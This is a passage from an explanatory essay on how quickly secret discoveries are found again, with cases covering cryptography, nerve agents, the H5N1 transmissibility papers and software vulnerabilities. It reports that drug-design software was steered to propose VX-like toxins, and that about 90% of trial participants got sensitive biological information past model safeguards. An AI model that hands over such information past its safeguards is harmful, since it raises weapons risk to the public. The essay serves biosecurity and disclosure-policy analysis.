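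Few people outside government were in a position to ask that question. Diffie and Landau describe cryptography before the 1970s as virtually the exclusive property of the military. Hellman's colleagues told him he was crazy to compete with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, which had spent heavily on the subject for decades. The lag might have been shorter if computer networks had arrived earlier and brought a civilian need for encryption with them.

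### Were the public discoveries independent?

Historians had reason to be suspicious when GCHQ announced in 1997 that it had found these methods first, because it released retyped papers rather than the originals. One historian called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" in Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. But an American internal memo of 15 October 1976 supports at least part of GCHQ's account. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, quotes the memo, which assesses the damage done by Diffie and Hellman's work and credits Williamson's 1974 paper with the earlier discovery.

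Bomgardner calls the public disclosures "coincidental and inadvertent". The NSA would have had good reason to look for a leak, and the researchers reached the idea in very different ways. Ellis started from a noisy telephone line, Merkle from stolen keys and Diffie from signatures. GCHQ also found the factoring system before the one based on powers, while the academics found them in the opposite order. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Campbell that he had heard many anecdotes of mathematical ideas passing between secret and public research in both directions, but nobody has produced evidence that this idea did.

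The public discoverers were less independent of one another. Merkle had explained his method to a friend, Peter Blatman, who knew Diffie. In *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, Merkle quotes Diffie as saying that he at first persuaded Blatman it was impossible, but then "went back to thinking about the problem". The public work therefore counts as between one and two independent discoveries of the idea.

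GCHQ underestimated how close outsiders were to a working system. After Diffie and Hellman presented an early paper in June 1976, Ellis wrote in a classified report that the two had little idea how to build one. By Diffie's account, Hellman had already found the key exchange in May. Ellis may have misjudged them because he was used to outsiders being far behind, whereas the fission physicists of 1939 had overestimated their competition.

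GCHQ did little with its lead. By August 1976 Williamson had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove his method secure or ask outside mathematicians for help. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency missed the significance of its discovery. Armies can distribute keys through the chain of command, so they have less need to communicate securely with strangers. American engineers designing equipment to verify arms control treaties learned of the idea from *Scientific American*, and by 1986 they had installed RSA in monitoring devices around a Soviet nuclear test site. Secrecy did delay strong encryption for the people whose messages the NSA wanted to read. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, expected the loss of that advantage to cause serious trouble, but Bomgardner thinks the agency coped well.

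### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages sent by cash machines. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read their messages.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed the cipher, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew by 1974 of what is now called differential cryptanalysis, a general way of testing ciphers. The tester encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and checks whether some differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they should. Such patterns reveal information about the key. IBM chose the cipher's internal tables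 to keep these patterns very weak. After discussions with the NSA, the company decided not to explain the tables, because doing so would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Walter Tuchman, another member of the team, recalled that they numbered their documents and "locked them up in safes", according to the encyclopedia entry *Data Encryption Standard*.

Some of the ideas appeared in public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke the original version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the technique that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without saying how it worked, and in 1990 Sean Murphy and then Biham and Shamir published the technique. The public discovery therefore came 14 to 16 years after the secret one, a lag about three times as long as for the idea of public-key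 cryptography.

A shortage of capable people only partly explains this. In 1976 seven researchers, including Diffie, Hellman and Merkle, studied the published tables of DES and worked out several of IBM's design rules. They found traces of the defence, but apparently not the attack it was meant to stop. The public knew that IBM and the NSA were hiding something but guessed wrong about what it was, unlike some of the expelled students in Bostrom's story about a ban on nuclear physics, who correctly guess the reason for the ban.

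Incentives also drew outsiders to other work. Public-key cryptography was new and commercially promising, and its inventors invited people to break their systems. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break his simplest knapsack system. Shamir did so in 1982, and several other researchers presented related attacks at a conference that year. Merkle raised the prize to $1,000 for a harder version and had to pay that too, two years later. These outsiders were clearly good enough to break ciphers, but nobody was offering a prize for a general method of attack that might not exist.

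IBM's precautions probably also prolonged the secret. DES was the obvious cipher for academics to attack, and IBM had built it to resist this technique. Even Biham and Shamir's best attack required the target machine to encrypt about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which made it useless in practice. A researcher who tried the idea on DES in 1980 might well have seen nothing interesting and given up. FEAL was much easier to attack, and both den Boer and Murphy published attacks on it.

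In this case the defenders used the time that secrecy gave them. When the technique became public, DES had already resisted it for over a decade, which counts against the claim that withholding dangerous knowledge is futile. But secrecy left anyone exposed who used a cipher whose designers had not known about the attack. The NSA partly intended this, since it wanted to keep an advantage over other countries.

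The lag of 14 to 16 years should be treated as a maximum because other countries could have made the same discoveries sooner and kept them secret. If a Soviet agency had discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980, it would not have told anyone. Even IBM may not have been first. The NSA's concern suggests that it already knew the technique, in which case IBM had rediscovered it after an unknown lag. Ellis may not have been first either. An NSA director later claimed that his agency had found public-key cryptography before him, though he never offered evidence.

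### A method the designers seem to have missed

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, of Mitsubishi Electric, presented another attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis. It looks for simple arithmetical relationships between a message, its encrypted form and the key that hold slightly more or less often than they would by chance. The attack described in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) also needed about 140 trillion messages to break the full cipher, but the attacker no longer had to choose them.

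One of IBM's rules for the tables happened to give some protection against the attack. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule would have given more, but that as far as he remembers, the team did not use it. This suggests that IBM had not anticipated the attack, although his recollection cannot establish what the NSA knew. Ellis likewise admits that nobody in his closed community had anticipated Merkle and Hellman's knapsack system, but this did them little harm because the system turned out to be insecure.

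Matsui worked in a much busier field than the outsiders of the 1970s. Kaliski and Robshaw trace his method to an attack on FEAL that he and a colleague published in 1992, only two years after differential cryptanalysis became public. An organization years ahead on one problem can therefore be behind on a closely related one. A government that assumes it knows every serious attack may leave its systems exposed.

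### Secrets that nobody found again

Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal a cryptographic secret only when they can gain nothing more by keeping it. This is usually after someone else has published it. GCHQ announced its discovery two decades after the academics announced theirs, and Coppersmith wrote four years after Biham and Shamir's first papers. To use invented numbers, if an agency had made 100 discoveries in the 1970s and outsiders had since found ten of them, the public might know of only those ten.

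These cases show that outsiders can match secret research without a leak, and that a result can stay out of public view for well over a decade even when experts are studying a product designed around it. They don't show what share of secrets outsiders eventually find, and the known lags are probably shorter than typical ones. A list of such cases made in 1987, for example, could not have included differential cryptanalysis, which had by then been secret for at least 13 years. The agencies know more, but they can't be sure what foreign agencies have found. Kibler wrote in 1979 of ideas known "(as we suppose) only to us". He could only suppose this, because a foreign agency with the same ideas would also have kept them secret.

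## Nerve agents and altered influenza viruses

The chemist who found the first nerve agent was looking for an insecticide, unlike the designers of the hydrogen bomb, who wanted a weapon. Nerve agents are poisons that block an enzyme the nervous system depends on, and very small amounts can kill. In the 1930s manufacturers made most pesticides from hydrocarbons. Germany had no oil of its own, so the chemical company I.G. Farben looked for alternatives, according to the London Review of Books review of *Toxic*, Dan Kaszeta's history of nerve agents.

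On 23 December 1936, the I.G. Farben chemist Gerhard Schrader was accidentally exposed to a drop of a new compound, which gave him a headache, narrowed his pupils and made it hard to breathe. The medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* notes that a 1935 government ordinance obliged the company to report the event to the German War Office. The army took over the compound, later called tabun. Schrader's team made a second agent, sarin, in 1938, and the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn made a third, soman, in 1944 while studying how such poisons work. Both men were building on tabun, so these later discoveries are weak evidence of how often people discover nerve agents independently.

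### A monopoly that Germany doubted

Germany had produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun by the end of the war, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* (Břízová and Pitschmann, 2023). It never used the agent in battle, perhaps partly because some of the people in charge of it believed the Allies had it too.

In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, an I.G. Farben chemist who oversaw poison gas production, what the Allies were doing. Ambros later told the Nuremberg Military Tribunal that Hitler believed Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that other countries probably knew of it, because tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902 and sarin in patents. He expected them to copy both agents quickly and to make far more than Germany could. Ambros was a defendant, and it suited him to have argued against gas warfare. But according to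 HistoryNet, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, also described the meeting in his memoirs. Kaszeta thinks that fear of a similar American weapon and the difficulty of moving the munitions safely may have contributed to Germany's decision not to use nerve agents. The chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, writing in The New Atlantis (2010), cites the views of German intelligence as part of the explanation.

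The Allies had no nerve agents. William King's history of British nerve agent policy starts with the discovery of the German stocks at the end of the war. Ambros had overestimated the competition, as Fermi and the French physicists had in 1939, but his mistake may have helped keep Germany from using its nerve agents.

If Ambros was right about 1902, tabun was in the chemical literature for more than thirty years before anyone realized how dangerous it was. In that case, Germany kept the danger secret, not the substance, and chemists in several countries could have read the same publications. Even so, nobody outside Germany is known to have discovered the danger for a little over eight years. If the chance of rediscovery had been one in three each year, as the Soviet hydrogen bomb might suggest, the chance of so long a gap would have been only about 4%. At 10% a year, it would have been about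 43%, so the gap does not show that tabun was especially hard to find.

Britain came fairly close to discovering the German nerve agents independently. In the late 1930s the chemist Bernard Saunders began secret work on very toxic compounds in preparation for war. One of them, which he first described in 1941, is a weaker relative of the German agents. Saunders was deliberately looking for poisons, yet he missed the stronger compounds that Schrader had found by accident while working on insecticides. This is only one case on each side, and Schrader's company had a strong commercial reason to try a great many compounds.

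### A second class of agents

After the war, chemists kept searching the same broad family of compounds for insecticides, and in the early 1950s they found a new class of even more dangerous ones, later called V-agents. Ranajit Ghosh of the British company ICI prepared the first well-known example in 1952. According to Discover's *VX Nerve Agent*, which mistakenly places the Swiss pharmaceutical company Sandoz in Germany, Sandoz found compounds of this type in the same year. Břízová and Pitschmann trace the class to research in Sweden, Britain and Germany that was originally meant for farming or medicine.

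The Swedish work, however, had a military purpose. Sweden's defence research institute had learned of the German tabun stocks and in 1950 recruited a young chemist, Lars-Erik Tammelin, to study nerve gas and ways to counter it. His research led him to close relatives of the V-agents. It also produced a muscle relaxant that surgeons later used.

There were therefore between two and four discoveries within a few years, depending on the account and on how similar the compounds have to be. The companies probably worked independently, since each had a commercial reason to keep promising compounds to itself, but none of these accounts documents what they knew of each other's work. All of them were working after Schrader, whose products the Allies had captured and whom Britain had tried to hire by 1950, so chemists in this field had good reason to know that the family contained powerful nerve poisons.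 That knowledge and a growing market for insecticides may explain why discoveries came so much faster than between 1936 and 1945.

ICI sold one of the compounds openly from 1954 until 1958, when it withdrew the product because it was too toxic for farm use. The British defence laboratory at Porton Down had meanwhile taken an interest, and Britain passed what it knew to the United States, which mass-produced the V-agent VX as a weapon. Sources disagree about who first made VX. American Scientist's *Nerve Agents* credits an ICI laboratory, while the London Review of Books credits Porton Down. If ICI made it, the search for insecticides produced the weapon itself; otherwise, military chemists deliberately developed it from what that search had found.

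The Soviet version of VX does not count as a rediscovery. A Moscow institute had orders to recreate VX, but American intelligence planted false information that led it to a different V-agent, which the London Review of Books calls inferior. Břízová and Pitschmann estimate that the Soviet Union made about 15,000 tonnes of it, more than three times the American output of VX.

These cases are relevant to Matt Clancy's worry that few people will be looking for a discovery whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Nobody at ICI or Sandoz needed to be looking for a nerve agent to find one. Insects and people depend on much the same enzyme, so anyone looking for a better insecticide of this kind may unintentionally find a chemical that is more poisonous to people. When a hazard is this closely related to a profitable product, its rediscovery rate depends on how many companies want the product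 rather than how many people want a weapon. Keeping the hazard secret doesn't reduce the number of companies, and may increase it, because companies that don't know of the danger have no reason to avoid the product.

The agents were all discovered by large organizations, though, which took their results to a government or a market. The cult Aum Shinrikyo copied one of these agents rather than discovering a new one.

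### Two influenza papers in 2011

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. He called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

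The American government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with no legal power over either journal. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Researchers with a legitimate need would still be able to get them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no earlier case in which the results of publicly funded research were withheld after submission because they might be misused.

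In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the board voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Redaction could have protected only the method, because Fouchier had announced before the board met that such a virus was possible, and the news had spread worldwide.

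### One discovery or two?

Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments were two discoveries, judged by the laboratory work. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes Kawaoka's as a different type of experiment that led to the same general conclusion. If either man had not disclosed his result, the world would still have learned from the other within months that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals.

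But the two projects had much the same origin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both, and according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both fitted published research agendas from an American expert panel in 2006 and the World Health Organization in 2009. NIH spending on influenza research had risen from $196 million to $261 million in one year. Two prominent laboratories had the same question, the same funder and the same published reasons for thinking the answer important, so it is not much of a coincidence that they finished at about the same time.

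Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has a 50% chance of backing a topic, and that two laboratories each have a 40% chance of success if it does and none if it doesn't. Someone who doesn't know the funder's decision would give each laboratory a 20% chance. But if one succeeds, the other's chance rises to 40%, because the funder must have backed the topic. Treating the two successes as independent therefore makes the discovery look more inevitable than it was, since a different decision by the funder would have prevented both.

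The answer therefore depends on who is deciding. For a virologist deciding whether to withhold a result, the other laboratory was a second source, so secrecy would have achieved little. The NIH could have declined to fund the work at both laboratories, so for the agency the two results were close to a single discovery. The same probably holds for other discoveries made by more than one laboratory in fields with few funders.

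### A pause that held

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year. The virologists had some advantages over Szilard, who had failed to get a similar agreement in 1939. The leading laboratories had already finished their experiments and secured the credit, the best-known researchers signed, and signing initially committed them to only 60 days. The pause did nothing to contain the results that had caused the alarm.

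Officials used the time to develop a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments of this type to fund, which the American government adopted in February 2013. Its first condition was that the virus "could be produced through a natural evolutionary process". Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven conditions. Studying a virus that might evolve naturally could help people prepare for it, but if a virus would almost certainly never evolve naturally, the main way it could cause an outbreak is through an accident or theft at the laboratory that made it.

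This is in effect a test of inevitability, but it covers only what evolution might produce. Another laboratory could still make a virus that would never arise in nature, and the principle works best if most laboratories follow it. Epstein criticizes the 2024 American policy for omitting the principle, and notes that the policy, like earlier ones, covers only research that the government funds.

### Software that proposed known nerve agents

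In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about potential misuses of artificial intelligence. The company designed drugs with a program called MegaSyn, which it normally steered away from toxic molecules. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins had the program seek out toxic molecules instead.

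Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that an AI drug discovery program proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included VX, several other known chemical weapons and many new substances that the program predicted would be more toxic than VX. The nerve agents had not been in its training data, so in a sense it rediscovered them. Urbina and his colleagues published an account of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

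The discovery was heavily assisted. Urbina and Ekins knew that VX existed and asked for molecules like it, although they did not supply its structure. They had also used the program before to look for drugs for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Those drugs act on the same enzyme as VX, which is another case of a useful product closely resembling a poison. They could identify the known weapons in the list only because public databases already described them. In 1950 the same list would have been 40,000 untested guesses, and a laboratory testing ten a day would have needed eleven years to get through it.

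The two men stopped there, without narrowing down the list or testing anything. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that past programmes have repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought it premature to regulate such software when no one had shown that it could readily lead to a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that proposing so many hazardous substances so quickly could still help someone make one faster.

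The German record supports Ouagrham-Gormley. One of the world's largest chemical companies, with the army's support, took about six years to get from a drop of tabun to large-scale production. Of the three wartime agents, only tabun reached mass production as a munition. Fertig's point matters most when a group lacks ideas, but a group that wanted a chemical weapon in 2020 could turn to VX and sarin, which were already well known. The demonstration is better evidence about discovery than about attacks. It suggests that once people know what sort of molecule to look for, a program can propose one within hours.

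### Tests of AI assistance in biology

Researchers have since tried to measure whether AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work, where Ouagrham-Gormley's objection applies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where an AI system raises a beginner's practical skills enough to do the work competently. A chatbot passing a written test about laboratory work does not qualify. The study recruited staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a routine exercise with bacteria.

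The largest such trial found that AI access had little effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues, at the research group Active Site, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group.

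Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so few that either group's true success rate could easily be double the other's. The partial results, by contrast, favor the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 parts of the work. A further analysis put the chance that AI helped people get through the intermediate steps at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners somewhat, but not enough to turn many of them into competent laboratory workers.

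AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses the Active Site trial alongside another from February 2026, in which AI substantially improved beginners' performance on biological problems that did not involve a laboratory. About 90% of participants in that trial had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Tacit knowledge probably accounts for much of the gap between the two results. Part of the gap may close as models improve, and those available at the end of 2026 are far more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested.

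Both trials tested whether beginners could do things that experts already know how to do. They therefore provide evidence about whether someone could use a dangerous technique, but very little about whether anyone would discover a new one. AI's effect on experts matters more for discovery. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let expert users try out and refine far more biological designs than before, and could greatly speed up a sophisticated group's search for dangerous ones. This is a forecast based on early examples, not a measurement. But Schrader was an expert with a large supply of compounds to try, and a trial with beginners would not have predicted what he found.

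## Software vulnerabilities before and after capable AI models

The rediscovery rate for software flaws can be estimated from thousands of dated discoveries, compared with only a handful for nerve agents or hydrogen bombs. Researchers report flaws to the companies and volunteers who maintain the programs, and databases record who reported each flaw and when. Each flaw is in a particular piece of code, so a maintainer can usually tell whether two people have found the same one. Some cases are unclear, such as two different flaws in the same stretch of code, but they are easier to settle than disputes over who discovered the conservation of energy.

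A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which nobody has released a fix, so even users who install every update are exposed. Someone who finds one can keep it secret, sell it or tell the maintainer, and many companies pay rewards called bug bounties for such reports. A finder who tells the maintainer often agrees to an embargo, during which both keep the flaw secret while the maintainer fixes it.

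### A stockpile of secret flaws

The best evidence from before capable AI comes from a private group that collected zero-days and kept them secret. Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as roughly what a sophisticated state might hold.

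Unlike Merton's list of multiples, a collection like this includes the flaws that nobody else found, because BUSBY acquired them before anyone could know whether others would find them. It also avoids the problem of forestalling, because BUSBY published almost nothing and everyone else kept searching.

In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpile. Over the whole 14 years they found about 40%. The median for 90-day periods was only 0.87%, equivalent to about 3.4% a year. This rate is lower than the one-year median because discoveries came unevenly. In many short periods nobody found anything, and the median for 30-day periods was zero. The 90-day figure therefore slightly understates the risk that others would find a secret vulnerability.

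In the same study, Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years before someone outside the group found and disclosed the flaw behind it. If the rate is constant, that means a chance of about 14% a year, more than twice the headline figure of 5.76%. Much of the difference probably comes from which exploits they counted. The lifetime estimate uses the 127 exploits with suitable dates and leaves out flaws in abandoned software, which nobody will ever repair. The 5.76% figure uses a larger group, including exploits whose fate was unknown. Over twenty years, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw is about 70% at the lower rate and about 95% at the higher one.

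The lifetimes also allow a rough test of the constant rate, which was the weakest assumption in Clancy's estimate for science. With an average life of 6.9 years and a constant rate, a quarter of the exploits should be gone after 2.0 years, half after 4.8 and three quarters after 9.6. The observed survival curve gives 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years, so the assumption fits quite well apart from some extra losses at the start. Science may be different, since a program's code can stay the same for years while the knowledge around a scientific problem keeps growing.

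Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict a long or short life, such as the type of flaw, the operating system or whether the program's code was public. They found no statistically significant ones, though with so few exploits they could have missed a real difference. A former manager of exploit developers doubted that any such feature existed. The manager thought the best sign of a long life was that other researchers had already searched thoroughly for flaws of the same kind and missed this one.

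All these rates are minimums in one respect, because Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public. If a foreign agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the exploit still counted as unknown, just as outsiders would not have heard about a Soviet discovery of differential cryptanalysis. A smaller error makes the rates too high. Some exploits rely on several flaws, and the discovery of any one could end the exploit's life while the others remained secret.

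### Flaws reported to their makers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), another study from that year, started with reported flaws and counted how often a second, independent party reported the same one. It covered only the more serious flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption.

People still quote the study's first version, from July 2017, which put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. Many of the duplicates for the Chrome browser were repeat reports of the same flaw from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person. Herr and Schneier had also overreached in applying their rates to the NSA. The original abstract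 suggested that rediscovery of flaws the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but nobody outside the government knew enough about its stockpile to support that. The revised version, published in October, dropped the claim and lowered the overall rate to 12.7%.

| Sample | Size | Share that others also found | When a second find could count |
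|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's stockpile | 207 exploits | 5.76% in a median year; about 40% over 14 years | At any time, if the finder disclosed it |
| Chrome | 1,798 flaws | 10.8% | Until the fix became public |
| Firefox | 472 flaws | 14.0% | The same |
| Android | 352 flaws | 21.9% | The same |
| OpenSSL | 57 flaws | 3.5% | The same |

The low figure for OpenSSL is doubtful. Two groups reported Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other in April 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but the project's records credit only one of them. A person connected with OpenSSL also suggested that open-source projects may release a fix in as little as a week, which leaves little time for a second report.

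The last column of the table is important for interpreting the rates. Herr and colleagues present their results as yearly rates, but almost nobody reports a flaw after the fix is out, so the count for most flaws must have stopped well before a year had passed. More than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. If Chrome's first-month rate of 6.9% had continued, others would have found 58% of the flaws within a year, but the recorded figure was 10.2%. For a flaw that stays unrepaired, the real figure should lie between the two, and BUSBY's experience suggests that it is much closer to 10.2%.

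Duplicate discoveries also come early because researchers follow one another. Several people told Ablon and Bogart that a newly disclosed flaw draws other researchers to the same part of the code, and one compared it to children's soccer, where everybody runs towards the ball. A hint that a particular piece of software contains a flaw may be enough for an experienced exploit developer to find it, so some discoveries that look independent in the records probably began with a rumour or a rival's earlier success.

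Some flaws were also far easier to find than others. If every Chrome flaw had been equally likely to attract a second report, then by the Poisson formula about 6% of the flaws with any duplicate should have had two or more. The actual share was about 20%. For Firefox and Android it was about 30%, against predictions of 7% and 12% respectively, and one flaw had 11 duplicates. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in scientific discoveries, although for software flaws, differences in repair time would also lengthen the tail.

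The most severe software flaws were not more likely than others to be found by more than one person. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a duplicate, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. In structural biology, the most valuable targets drew the most duplication. Severe flaws are valuable too, but they may be harder to find. Researchers can also judge a protein's likely importance before they start work on it, whereas a bug hunter usually learns how severe a flaw is only after finding it.

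The 2017 studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when any two independent parties found it, including a company's own testers, and they studied only programs with publicly available code. Ablon and Bogart compared the flaws found by one skilled, secretive group with those found by the public, and about 60% of the exploits were for closed software, mostly Microsoft's. People looking for flaws to exploit may also use different methods from people looking for flaws to report. Automatic testing, for instance, tends to find different flaws than reading code does. When the RAND estimate is based on lifetimes, it is 14% a year, close to the overall Harvard figure of 12.7%, though the two numbers measure different things.

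### When a government finds a flaw

The American government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose software vulnerabilities it knows about. Officials from several agencies choose whether to tell the maintainer about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, policing or military use. Disclosure protects everyone who uses the software, but the government usually loses a way into its targets' computers.

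In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions officials ask when deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability. They ask how likely it is that someone else will discover it, how widely people use the software, how much harm an adversary could do, whether the government would notice if somebody else used the flaw, and how badly the government needs the intelligence. Officials can also use a flaw briefly and then disclose it.

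This makes the rediscovery rate directly relevant to policy, which is rare for the secrets in the earlier cases. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a process run in good faith would rarely result in a vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile. The article also cites two critics who think the process is badly equipped to answer such technical questions.

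Even if each flaw is unlikely to be rediscovered, an agency that stockpiles many of them is likely to lose at least one. Herr and Schneier mention an estimate by researchers at Columbia University that implied an NSA stock of 50 to 250 vulnerabilities. If an agency holds 50 and each independently has a 5.76% chance of public rediscovery in a year, the chance that all of them stay secret is 0.9424^50, or about 5%. The agency can be fairly sure that any particular flaw will last the year, but it can also be almost certain that it will lose at least one, without knowing in advance which.

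Ablon and Bogart point out that if different finders rarely discover the same flaws, that supports keeping flaws secret. Flaws may be so plentiful that repairing one hardly protects anyone, because an attacker will find another, or so hard to find that an adversary probably won't have the same one. But even a small chance of rediscovery may be unacceptable if the software runs hospitals or power stations. The rediscovery rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep a flaw secret, because the harm from rediscovery varies so much from one flaw to the next.

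The only public sample of vulnerabilities held by the NSA comes from a theft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released some of the agency's tools. Someone else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities these tools exploited, and the software's maker had fixed it. Herr and colleagues rightly treat the resulting rediscovery rate of 20% with suspicion, because five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Another of the stolen vulnerabilities enabled WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017. An agency that considered only the rediscovery rate would have overlooked the risk of theft, which is how this vulnerability became public.

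### Duplicate reports in 2026

An embargo keeps a flaw secret for much less time than a stockpile does, and until recently most maintainers thought embargoes were fairly safe. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, questioned whether they still were on oss-security, a public mailing list about security flaws. He started a discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), referring to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that people were using to search code. Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers with such tools. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw an AI model had found, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo.

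Stanley's first worry was that a flaw one researcher discussed with a model might later surface in an answer to someone else, since companies that run AI services may train new models on what their users type. Greg Dahlman replied that such leaks would take too long to matter much, because these lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes far longer. Jacob Bachmeyer thought the greater risk was that a second person would ask a similar model a similar question. He concluded that maintainers should treat every flaw found with an AI model as already public.

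Two developers then reported that duplicates were arriving. Clemens Lang, of the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using AI had reported the same flaws while an embargo was still in force. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. In May, Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws reported to Samba arrived more than once.

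A third is more than twice the Harvard study's overall rate, so it is tempting to conclude that AI has more than doubled the rate of rediscovery. The figures don't support that:

- Bagnall gave an impression from one project, and nobody has published Samba's rate for earlier years.
- He counted valid flaws of any severity. Herr and colleagues left out most of the lesser ones, which Bugcrowd's figures suggest are duplicated more often.
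- The share for Android was already 21.9% in 2015 and 2016, and Bugcrowd's second category reached 28.1%. A third is high, but not far outside the old range.
- Quick duplicates are not new either. For Chrome, more of them arrived in the first week than in any later period.
- Maintainers who had seen no duplicates had less reason to join the discussion.

A large increase in reports would also raise the share of duplicates, even if no flaw has become easier for any one person to find. The cause of the duplicates hardly matters for an embargo, because the chance that somebody else has the flaw goes up either way. But it matters a good deal for a forecast, since duplicates may decline again if a maintainer repairs the easy flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

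One participant doubted the reports altogether. A poster using the name ROI AI had sent about a dozen flaws to a large project and said that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is weak evidence: at a rate of one in three, a dozen reports without a single duplicate would be unusual, but at the 2017 rate it would happen about one time in five. Bachmeyer also noted that many projects no longer answer AI-generated reports that they reject, so silence proves little. (He came to suspect that he was arguing with a machine promoting a product.)

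The accounts of duplicate discoveries are most convincing when taken together. Lang and Kroah-Hartman both handle security reports as part of their work, and both describe separate groups finding the same flaw within days. Neither says how often this happens, so their messages show that a flaw can now be rediscovered during a two-week embargo, but not that this usually happens.

### Whether to treat AI-found flaws as public

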